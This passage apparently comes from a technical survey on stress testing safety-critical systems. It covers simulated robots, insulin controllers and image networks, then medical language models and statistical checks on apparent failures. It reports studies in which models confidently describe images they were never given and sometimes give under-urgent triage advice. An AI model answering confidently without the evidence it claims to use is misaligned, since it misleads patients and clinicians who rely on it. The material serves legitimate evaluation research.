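The reward may explain part of the difference. During tuning, a penalty of 500 for runs without a collision gave a collision rate of 45% and an average log-likelihood of −2,465, while a penalty of 10,000 gave 96% and −5,360. A tester should therefore report both how many failures the search found and how likely they are, and not assume that the best sequence found is the most likely one.

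In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated eye-surgery robot that withdraws a needle through a fixed opening. They described each starting position by two angles and a depth, and kept only positions the robot could reach. When they instead picked points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates, fewer than 5% were usable.

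The robot failed in 3.4% of random tests and 89.5% of tests chosen by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous inputs found so far. The researchers then compared this version of the robot with an older one that had a known defect that appeared when two motors were near their limits.

| Controller | Failures, random tests | Failures, genetic search |
|---|---|---|
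| With the defect | 3.33% | 91.26% |
| Repaired | 3.39% | 89.49% |

Random testing did not show that the repair had helped. With genetic search, the difference after the repair was larger than the variation between the four repetitions, probably because the search ran about 13 times as many tests near the motor limits as random testing did. This evidence is still indirect, because the researchers couldn't tell which failures the defect had caused.

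The researchers also divided the whole range of starting positions into 5,075 cells and tested one position in each, but this revealed only three of the seven failure patterns they found in total.

### Estimating how often failures occur

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Random tests can estimate that probability, but a search for failures can't, because it deliberately runs dangerous sequences more often than they would occur. One of Jiang and colleagues' random batches had 4,603 tests. If all of them had passed, the researchers could have been 99% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%.

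Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from a more dangerous distribution q instead of the realistic one p, and estimates the failure probability as

(1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the kind of weight used earlier to simulate a changed patient population.

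Suppose the system with four sensor errors fails only when they add up to at least 6. Four errors of 1.5 are then the most likely failure, but many other combinations also fail. The sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, so failure requires a sum at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the true failure probability is 0.135%. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the tester would expect one or two failures.

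If the tester instead draws each error from a normal distribution centred on 1.5, half of the runs fail. A run whose errors add up to S gets a weight of e^(4.5 − 1.5S), which is 0.011 when S is 6 and smaller for larger sums. The estimate from 1,000 of these runs has a standard error of about 0.008 percentage points. Ordinary simulation would need about 218,000 runs to be as precise.

The result can be badly wrong if q almost never produces some kinds of failure. If the system also fails when the errors add up to −6 or less, the true failure probability doubles to 0.27%, but the tester's runs would almost never include such a sum, so the estimate would stay near 0.135% and look precise. A run that did include one would have a weight of at least 700,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the extreme weights can make the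 estimate collapse even when the simulation produces many failures.

In *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used importance sampling to estimate how often a patient's glucose would fall below 70 mg/dL overnight under automated insulin delivery. For three virtual patients, they varied the evening meal, the length of the overnight fast and 61 physiological quantities. To find a suitable sampling distribution q, they ran 1,000 simulations, moved q towards the 1% with the lowest glucose, and repeated.

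In 100,000 simulated nights per patient, this produced between 2 and 10 times as many low-glucose events as ordinary simulation, and the variance of the estimates was 2 to 4 times lower. But the sampler concentrated on overeating, so it may have sampled other causes too little. The estimates also depend on the assumed distribution p. The researchers had little data on how people with type 1 diabetes eat, so they identified likely patients in a general US nutrition survey, and they had to assume how much each patient's physiology varies.

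### Making simulated images realistic with DESIGNATE

A simulator for a model that uses a camera also has to produce convincing images. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, introduced DESIGNATE, which combines a search with a GAN. It looks for difficult single images, not sequences. They tested it on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene:

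1. Choose a position and direction for the car in a driving simulator, which returns a map of what each pixel shows.
2. Use a GAN trained on European street scenes to turn the map into a realistic image.
3. Run the network under test on the image and compare its answer with the map. For cars, the score is the number of pixels correctly labelled "car", divided by the number that either the map or the network labels "car".
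4. Use a genetic algorithm to find positions that give low scores and images unlike those already found.

The researchers added up to 900 of these images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on 500 real street photographs. They did the same for a network that recognises rocks and sand in images from Mars, using 966 real images.

| Retraining | Median score, street | Median score, Mars |
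|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Original images only | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Random positions, with GAN | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Search, without GAN | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Because the test images were real, the network can't have improved merely by getting used to generated images. The results with random positions and without the GAN suggest that both the search and the realism contributed. On Mars, the score at the 75th percentile fell from 0.77 to 0.69, but retraining on the original images alone lowered it to 0.63, so the added images probably didn't cause the decline.

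### When the failure belongs to the simulator

The main objection to all these methods is that a failure may come from a fault in the simulator rather than the system. This is more likely with a search than with random testing, because a search favours any simulator error that makes failure easy. In the Mars experiment, searching without the GAN found images with a median score of only 0.32, compared with 0.49 for DESIGNATE, but adding them to the training data helped less than retraining on the original images alone. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the low scores to the simulator's crude images.

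The GAN can also introduce errors, such as leaving out a car that is on the map. For street scenes, the researchers therefore discarded an image if the network did much better on the simulator's version than on the GAN's. This filter may also remove some real failures, so a person should check a sample of the discarded images.

When a failure is a sequence of events, the tester can replay it and ask an expert whether it could happen. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which one aircraft suddenly flew at another. They judged these even less likely than their model implied, because the model left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft. The tester can also check whether any system could have avoided the failure. In four of the nine truck collisions from the diffusion model, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so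 Warner and colleagues attributed only the other five to the planner.

Rerunning a failure in a more detailed simulator can reveal errors in a simpler one. *DreamTest* (2026) searches a fast learned imitation of a simulator, then reruns the predicted failures in the simulator itself before counting them, though this doesn't show that the simulator is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a simulator can be accurate on average but wrong about extremes, and recommends comparing simulated and real extremes when safety is at stake. For an insulin simulator, that would mean comparing the lowest simulated and real glucose readings, as well as the averages.

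*Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) compared two diabetes patient simulators with each other and with clinical trial data. The adverse event rates in the simulators were similar, at 33.9% and 39.3%, but different situations could be causing the harm in each. A tester should therefore also rerun individual failures from one simulator in the other.

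Records from real patients provide a stronger check than simulation. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version of an insulin-dosing program. In 30 virtual patients, glucose was in the target range 84.9% of the time with both versions, but the simulation didn't trigger all the known differences between them.

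The researchers therefore ran both versions on live data from eight users, without letting the test affect any doses. They recorded the situations in which the outputs differed and simulated the next 24 hours from each one, using the user's own glucose and insulin records. At least 99% of the paired glucose values differed too little to matter clinically. A tester could check a failure found by a search in the same way, by finding similar situations in patients' records and starting the simulation from them.

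## Stress testing language models on medical questions

A pneumonia classifier or an insulin controller does one job and takes inputs in a fixed format. A large language model accepts almost any text, often with images, and replies in text, so the same model can name a rash, summarise a record or advise someone with chest pain. This variety makes it harder to choose test cases and to score the answers.

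Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Testers usually score them on benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are also online, so a model's training text may include the test questions, and a high score may partly reflect memorized answers.

Testers also can't adjust text as precisely as they can blur an image. Rewriting "crushing chest pain" as "my chest feels a bit tight" changes the symptom as well as the style, so someone with clinical knowledge has to check each altered case. The replies need interpreting too, since a long reply may contain several recommendations, and the same question can produce different replies on different runs.

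### Removing the image from a question

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on multiple-choice questions with medical images from the journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*. Without the images, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

A small fall in accuracy without the image may be reasonable, because the text may contain enough information to answer the question. The Microsoft Research team therefore selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many of them ask only "What is the diagnosis?" and list five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. The table also includes results with the options shuffled.

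| Model | With image | With image, shuffled | Without image | Without image, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 70.3% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 64.0% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 46.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Without the image, GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right (38%), while guessing would get about 35 right (20%). The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 31% to 45%, so luck doesn't explain the result. GPT-5 may have memorised some of the questions, or the options may contain clues, for example because one diagnosis appears more often in such quizzes than the others.

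GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored far below chance because it usually declined to answer and asked for a description of the image. That is the right response to a missing image, but an accuracy score counts it as a mistake. The prompt also discouraged this response by telling the models to reply only with an option. A tester should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. It tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy with images. That share includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 80% with images on four-option questions would keep 31% of that accuracy by guessing alone.

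They also found evidence that models use clues in the text, as well as memory, to answer questions. They took a small text-only model released a year before a chest X-ray benchmark and trained it on the benchmark's public training questions, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading model that was given the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It was unlikely to have memorised the held-out answers, so it must have inferred many of them from clues in the questions.

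In another test, Asadi and colleagues asked questions about images that they never supplied. On average, the models described details of the missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. If a photograph failed to upload in a clinic, a model could therefore still give a confident diagnosis. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Benchmark designers who use guessing to find questions with textual clues may therefore miss some of them.

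*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training can produce this behaviour. If the question alone predicts the answer almost as well as the question and image together, a model that ignores the image has nearly the lowest possible loss. This is a case of underspecification. The paper also reports that seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the subject area.

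### Shuffling and replacing the options

Shuffling the answer options doesn't change the right diagnosis, so it shouldn't affect accuracy. But GPT-5 answered 10 fewer questions correctly after shuffling when the images were left out. With the images included, shuffling raised its score by 8 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 improved too. Gu and colleagues suggest that chance may explain the gains, or that the image makes a model less sensitive to the order of the options.

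The totals don't show how many individual answers changed, which a contrastive test would count. If 10 answers went from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong, the net gain of 8 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04). If 30 improved and 22 got worse, the same net gain could easily be chance. The loss of 10 correct answers without the image is uncertain for the same reason. A tester can settle this by first running the unshuffled questions several times to see how many answers change without any shuffling.

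The researchers then replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Wrong options replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without image | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| With image | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

The rise with the image is expected, because a doctor looking at a rash can easily rule out a broken wrist. The fall without the image is more informative, because the question and the right answer stayed the same. The advantage over guessing must therefore have come from the original options. A model might recognise them from training, or it might pick the diagnosis that most resembles the others, since question writers tend to choose wrong options that are easy to confuse with the right one.

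In one variation, Gu and colleagues replaced a single wrong option with "Unknown", which is the correct answer when the image is missing. The models still tended to name a diagnosis. GPT-5's rate of choosing the original diagnosis rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. A model that ruled out "Unknown" and guessed among the other four options would also gain 5 points, from 20% to 25%. Gu and colleagues describe the gain as consistent across models, but in their figures o3's rate fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

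### Swapping the image

For 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

These percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 120, but not out of 40. The published examples have three swapped images per question, which would explain the 120 answers. Answers to the same question are related, but even if all 120 carry only as much information as 40 independent ones, the 95% interval for GPT-5's fall runs from about 12 to 51 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

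The cause is less clear, but the researchers think the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers. If GPT-5 ignored the new image, it should have repeated the old answer, but accuracy doesn't show whether a wrong answer was the old one or a third option. In the nine published examples, GPT-5 gave the new right answer five times, the old answer twice and a third option twice. Its accuracy of 51.7% was also well above chance, so it must have used the new images to some extent.

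The new images may also have been harder. The researchers found them through Google Image Search and checked that each matched its label, but they acknowledge that some may show the disease less clearly. GPT-4o did slightly better on the new images than on the originals (41.7% against 36.7%), which is weak evidence against that explanation. Asking clinicians to answer both versions would be a much better check.

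The models' explanations don't help much in finding the cause. When Gu and colleagues read a selection of them, they found that the models had justified some correct answers with features that weren't in the image.

The robustness score combines the results into one number, but two of its parts conflict. One part lowers a model's score if its accuracy falls when the image is removed. Another lowers it if the model stays above chance without the image on questions that need it. A model that reads images well and declines to answer without them does badly on the first part and well on the second, so the separate results are more useful than the combined score.

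### Changing how a patient tells the story

Benchmark questions usually describe a patient in tidy medical language, but real patients digress, get upset and contradict themselves. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 cases written by clinicians. Each case had a clean version and a version altered in one of six ways, with 40 cases for each type of change.

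| Change | Altered version |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | Adds 30% to 50% more text, such as a lost insurance card |
| Everyday language | "I've been throwing up blood" replaces the medical term |
| Contradiction | The patient denies drinking, but blood tests point to alcohol |
| Emotion | Adds phrases such as "I am absolutely terrified" |
| Order of events | Tells the story out of sequence |
| Identity | Changes the patient's age, sex or place of residence |

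The seven models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek's chat model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and three smaller Qwen3 models. One of the smaller models had extra medical training. Another was compressed to 4 bits per internal number, which lets it run on cheaper computers.

The published examples show how difficult it is to change only one thing. In the identity example, a 45-year-old male engineer reports a crushing feeling in the chest that lasts 10 minutes. The altered patient, a 68-year-old female cleaner, complains first about itchy feet and then says that her chest "felt a bit tight". A model that extracts different facts from these two stories isn't necessarily biased, because the stories contain different facts. In the emotion example, only the altered version mentions breathlessness, which is one of the facts the model should find. Such mismatches could help explain why DeepSeek and Gemini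 3 Pro scored higher on the emotional stories than on the clean ones.

An independent check can catch many of these mismatches. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 cases in patients' own words. A physician who hadn't seen any test results compared each rewrite with the original and found that eight had changed the facts or the apparent urgency. The researchers replaced those eight.

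### Calculating the flip rate

Shen and colleagues define the flip rate as

flip rate = (cases right on the clean version and wrong on the altered one) / (cases right on the clean version).

On the contradiction cases, GPT-5 answered 33 of the 40 clean versions correctly and got 9 of those 33 wrong after the change, a flip rate of 27%. The flip rate leaves out the 7 cases that GPT-5 got wrong at first, 5 of which it got right after the change.

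| Model | Right, clean | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right, altered | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 | 27% |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 | 10% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical training | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 50% |

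DeepSeek was right more often on the contradictory stories than on the clean ones, which its flip rate doesn't show. GPT-5 lost 9 correct answers and gained 5, a difference that could easily come from random variation in its answers (p = 0.42). The 95% intervals for the two models' flip rates overlap, at 15% to 44% for GPT-5 and 2% to 19% for DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues found a significant difference between these models (p = 0.039), but they made many comparisons, which calls for a stricter significance threshold.

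Papers define the flip rate differently, so their figures are comparable only if the definitions match. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts every changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Two of the models it tested had flip rates of about 19.5%, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8.

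The causes Shen and colleagues propose are speculative. They suggest that GPT-5 accepted patients' denials because its developers had trained it on human ratings that reward agreeable answers. Such training wouldn't explain the 5 cases it got right only after the contradiction appeared. Testing the idea would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

The comparison of the two 8-billion-parameter models is better designed because they differ only in medical training. The medically trained model did worse on both the clean and the altered cases. But this was one training run with one mix of medical texts, and the difference between its 14 losses and 6 gains could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The result is a reason to stress test a medically trained model, but it doesn't establish that medical training makes models less safe.

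### When a low flip rate reflects low ability

A model can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. If it gets only 4 of 40 clean cases right and still gets those 4 right after the change, its flip rate is zero, even though it got the other 36 wrong before the change and may get them all wrong afterwards. Testers should therefore report accuracy on both versions alongside the flip rate.

The compressed Qwen model had the lowest flip rate on the contradiction cases (5%) and on the everyday-language cases (3%). Shen and colleagues argue that this wasn't robustness, because the model did badly when it had to extract facts from a story. They measured this with the index

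(recall × purity) / log₁₀(tokens + 1),

where recall is the share of important facts the model found, purity is the share of its stated facts that were on the answer key, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its reply. On stories with irrelevant details, the compressed model's index fell from 2.67 to 1.06, compared with 4.98 for GPT-5. On emotional stories it was 0.41, compared with 6.14 for Gemini 3 Pro.

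The printed formula can't produce these numbers. A perfect reply of 99 tokens would score 0.5, so the researchers may have left out a factor of 10. The missing factor wouldn't affect comparisons between models, but the penalty for length would. A reply of 1,024 tokens, the maximum allowed, scores half as much as an equally accurate reply of 30 tokens. On the clean stories, the compressed model found 93% of the facts, about as many as the other models, so its lower index there came from longer replies or extra statements. Length can't explain the fifteenfold gap on the emotional stories, so the content of its replies there must have been much worse.

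This is good evidence that a model can keep its answers to simple questions and still fail to pick out the important facts. It doesn't show that low ability caused the low flip rate. The compressed model was right about 37 of the 40 contradictory stories, while GPT-5 was right about only 29. If the compressed model had lost the ability to make these judgements, it should have got many of them wrong.

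The design of the test may explain some of that success. The clean version of the published contradiction example also contains the contradiction. If the other cases are similar, a model that reported a contradiction in every story would always be right and never flip. Adding stories in which the patient's account agrees with the blood tests would expose such a model.

The results also don't isolate the effect of compression, because Shen and colleagues compare the compressed model with a different model, Qwen3-Max. The right comparison would be with the same Qwen3-32B before compression.

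### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health advice to the public. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues stress tested its triage recommendations, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

One stress test of a chatbot used 30 medical scenarios, each written with and without objective findings such as blood results, for a total of 60 patient descriptions. Each description had 16 versions, which combined four two-way choices: whether a friend or relative played down or exaggerated the problem, whether the patient had trouble getting care, whether the patient was Black or white, and whether the patient was a man or a woman. The design isolates the effect of each choice because the medical facts stay the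 same. For each of the 960 versions, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

The chatbot recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%). It recommended too much urgency in 65% of responses about patients who could safely stay at home, though it never sent them to the emergency department.

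The 52% error rate comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives 17%. The rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the tester picks, but the failure on asthma is still important.

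When the correct advice was a matter of judgement, a comment from a friend or relative raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all of the changed answers were still medically acceptable. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the data were compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher.

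Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the chatbot on a patient with suicidal thoughts who had considered taking pills. The chatbot displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses, but when they added normal blood results, the banner never appeared. Blood results have no bearing on the danger, so the chatbot clearly failed a contrastive test, and this finding doesn't depend on a disputed triage label.

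### How the answer format affects the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much these restrictions mattered by giving the same 60 descriptions, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They didn't test ChatGPT Health. The table shows the rate of under-triage on the four emergency descriptions.

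| Description | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in the patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in the patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

Two language models sorted the free-text answers into four lettered categories. Every answer they counted as under-triage was in the 24-to-48-hour category. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. None of the four categories fits that plan, and putting it under "24 to 48 hours" makes it look less urgent than it is.

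Requiring a model to answer with a multiple-choice letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in 0 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. GPT-5.2 chose the letter in 4 of 25 runs and also recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Testers should therefore try both formats and have clinicians read the answers when the two formats give different results.

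Each format produced new answers, so the experiments can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in scoring. Some failures persisted across formats. When asthma was described only by its symptoms, most answers in every format were less urgent than the emergency label, although the physician who reviewed the answers doubted that this label was the only acceptable one.

About 60% of the free-text answers depended on information that the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. A single-message test scores these answers as final advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) instead revealed each patient's story in up to three stages and judged whether a model recommended the right next step at each one. For example, a model should ask questions when a patient says "I feel dizzy", but recommend an ambulance if the patient then reports weakness on one side.

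The study tested 11 models on 269 stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. Many replies recommended care too early, which is safer than false reassurance but could send many people to hospital unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and classified the replies, so any systematic error in its judgement could affect both.

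### What has improved in newer models

On the 60 triage descriptions, the six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested gave acceptable advice 81.8% of the time with the original prompt, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions. With that prompt, the six models correctly sent every patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department.

More recent models have done better on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are far below 52%, but the cases were different, so the comparison doesn't measure how much any product has improved.

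Language models still respond poorly to mental health crises. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, missed fewer warning signs than older models and than physicians who had unlimited time to write their answers. OpenAI didn't publish an under-triage rate, so the claim can't be compared directly with the January results.

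The product has also changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a version based on a small GPT-5 model, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the release to US users in July. Rerunning the same 960 prompts on the current version would show whether the asthma and crisis-banner failures remain. A fair retest would also include new cases, because the original ones are now public and developers may have used them in training.

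## Checking that a failure found is real and acting on it

A team that searches widely enough for failures will seem to find some even in a model with no particular weakness. Suppose a model errs on 10% of patients in every group, and a team tests 200 groups for an unusually high error rate. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong, so the team should expect about 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests as 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m, which is 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100.

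These false alarms can look serious. If each of the 200 groups has 50 patients, the worst group will typically have 11 or 12 errors, an error rate of 22% or 24%. Among 50 new patients from that group, the team should expect only five errors.

### Confirming failures and limiting false reports

The simplest protection is to split the test cases at random before the search begins. The team searches one half, writes down an exact definition of each suspicious group, and then tests only those groups on the other half. If ten false alarms are retested at the 5% level, on average only 0.5 of them will be wrongly confirmed. All images of the same patient must go into the same half, or the second test will partly repeat the first. Splitting reduces precision, because halving the number of cases makes margins of error about 40% wider.

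*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) recommends such a split when the number of possible groups is unlimited. For a fixed list of groups, the team can use all the data and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported failures that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995:

1. For each of the m groups, compute a p-value. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model did equally well on that group and everyone else.
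2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Give the kth one a limit of (k/m) × α, where α is the false discovery rate the team will accept.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit. Report that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier examples tests five groups of customers with α = 0.05.

| k | Group | p-value | Limit | Reported |
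|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced eye disease | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | Handheld camera, no eye drops | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | Cataracts | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | Aged 65 or over | 0.041 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | Women | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Testing each group separately at the 5% level would have flagged four groups, but the procedure flags two. If the p-value for customers aged 65 or over had been 0.039, it would have met its limit, and the team would have reported the first four groups, including cataracts, even though the p-value for cataracts, 0.034, is above the limit in its own row.

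The stricter Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of making even one false report. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at 0.015, which is above 0.0125, and reports only advanced eye disease. A team deciding which groups to investigate can tolerate a few false leads, but one about to withdraw a product may prefer this method.

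With either method, m must count every group tested, not just the interesting ones. With 200 groups, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.00025. Overlapping groups, such as older customers and customers with cataracts, can also be a problem, because the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* proves that its version works in large samples for overlapping groups when each outcome is binary, such as right or wrong.

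Researchers have used both kinds of correction on clinical models. *A deep learning ECG model* describes a system that detects heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Its developers tested whether each diagnosis code in the patients' records was unusually common or rare among misclassified patients, and highlighted only codes with a false discovery rate below 1%.

Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, examined a model that predicts deterioration in hospital. Their program, AFISP, finds the part of the data where the model performs worst, learns short rules that describe the patients in it, and tests each rule using the Holm–Bonferroni method. Because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large dataset, they also required an effect size of at least 0.4. They reported 13 groups from 60,998 hospital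 stays, while the Slice Finder program returned 748, many of which overlapped.

Their p-values may still be too small. For patients with a nonspecific lung disease and no infection, the 95% interval for the AUC is 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the pass mark of 0.944, yet the corrected p-value is below 0.0001. The researchers tested 100 resampled scores, and treating these as 100 independent measurements would produce such a contradiction. The evidence of failure is more convincing for the group with the lowest AUC, patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, because its interval of 0.78 to 0.84 is entirely below the pass mark.

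### False findings in audits of language models

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured how many apparent weaknesses of a language model survive this kind of checking. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, JANUS computes the difference in error rate between questions that have the property and questions that don't. It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes/no labels among the questions, so any relation between a decoy and the errors is due to chance.

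Suppose four of 40 real properties and five of 100 decoys show a difference of at least 20 percentage points. Chance alone should then produce about 40 × 5/100 = 2 such properties, so perhaps half of the four are false findings. JANUS looks for a threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%. It then checks the remaining properties on separate questions, where the difference must have the same sign and be at least 10 points.

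The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark about long documents. In one analysis with a slightly different decoy threshold, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points. Only one of the 20 passed the decoy check, and none was confirmed on the separate questions, where the difference for the one that passed shrank from 36 points to 5. On the same benchmark, the slice-finding program SliceLine returned groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, which a team could easily have taken for real weaknesses.

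JANUS confirmed a weakness that the researchers had built in. When Claude had to follow a chain of three table lookups to find a code, it was wrong 65% of the time, compared with 7.5% when one lookup was enough.

Decoys had no advantage over the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. When the researchers shuffled the errors on LongBench so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of repetitions. With Benjamini–Hochberg and the same final check, the figure was 1.4%. In simulations with samples of this size, JANUS also missed most moderate weaknesses. It confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time and needed a difference of about 36 to 47 points to succeed 80% of the time. The 20 LongBench properties may therefore include real weaknesses that 115 questions were too few to confirm.

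In November, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a newer practice in which one AI model questions another and reports patterns in its behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English or drawing too many orange cats. The Google DeepMind team tried five existing methods, none of which included a statistical test. They checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and counted it as confirmed if the p-value was at most 0.05.

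| Method | Text tasks: reported | Text tasks: confirmed | Image tasks: reported | Image tasks: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Fixed list of topics | 6.0 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Fixed list, repeated queries | 7.5 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive search for edge cases | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Adaptive questions with a research log | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 3.5 |

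The figures are averages per run. Across the five methods, about two-thirds of the text patterns and three-fifths of the image patterns failed the check. Some of these may be real effects too small to detect with 100 queries. Allowing for this, the estimated share of false findings is 27% to 93% for text, depending on the method, and 51% to 67% for images.

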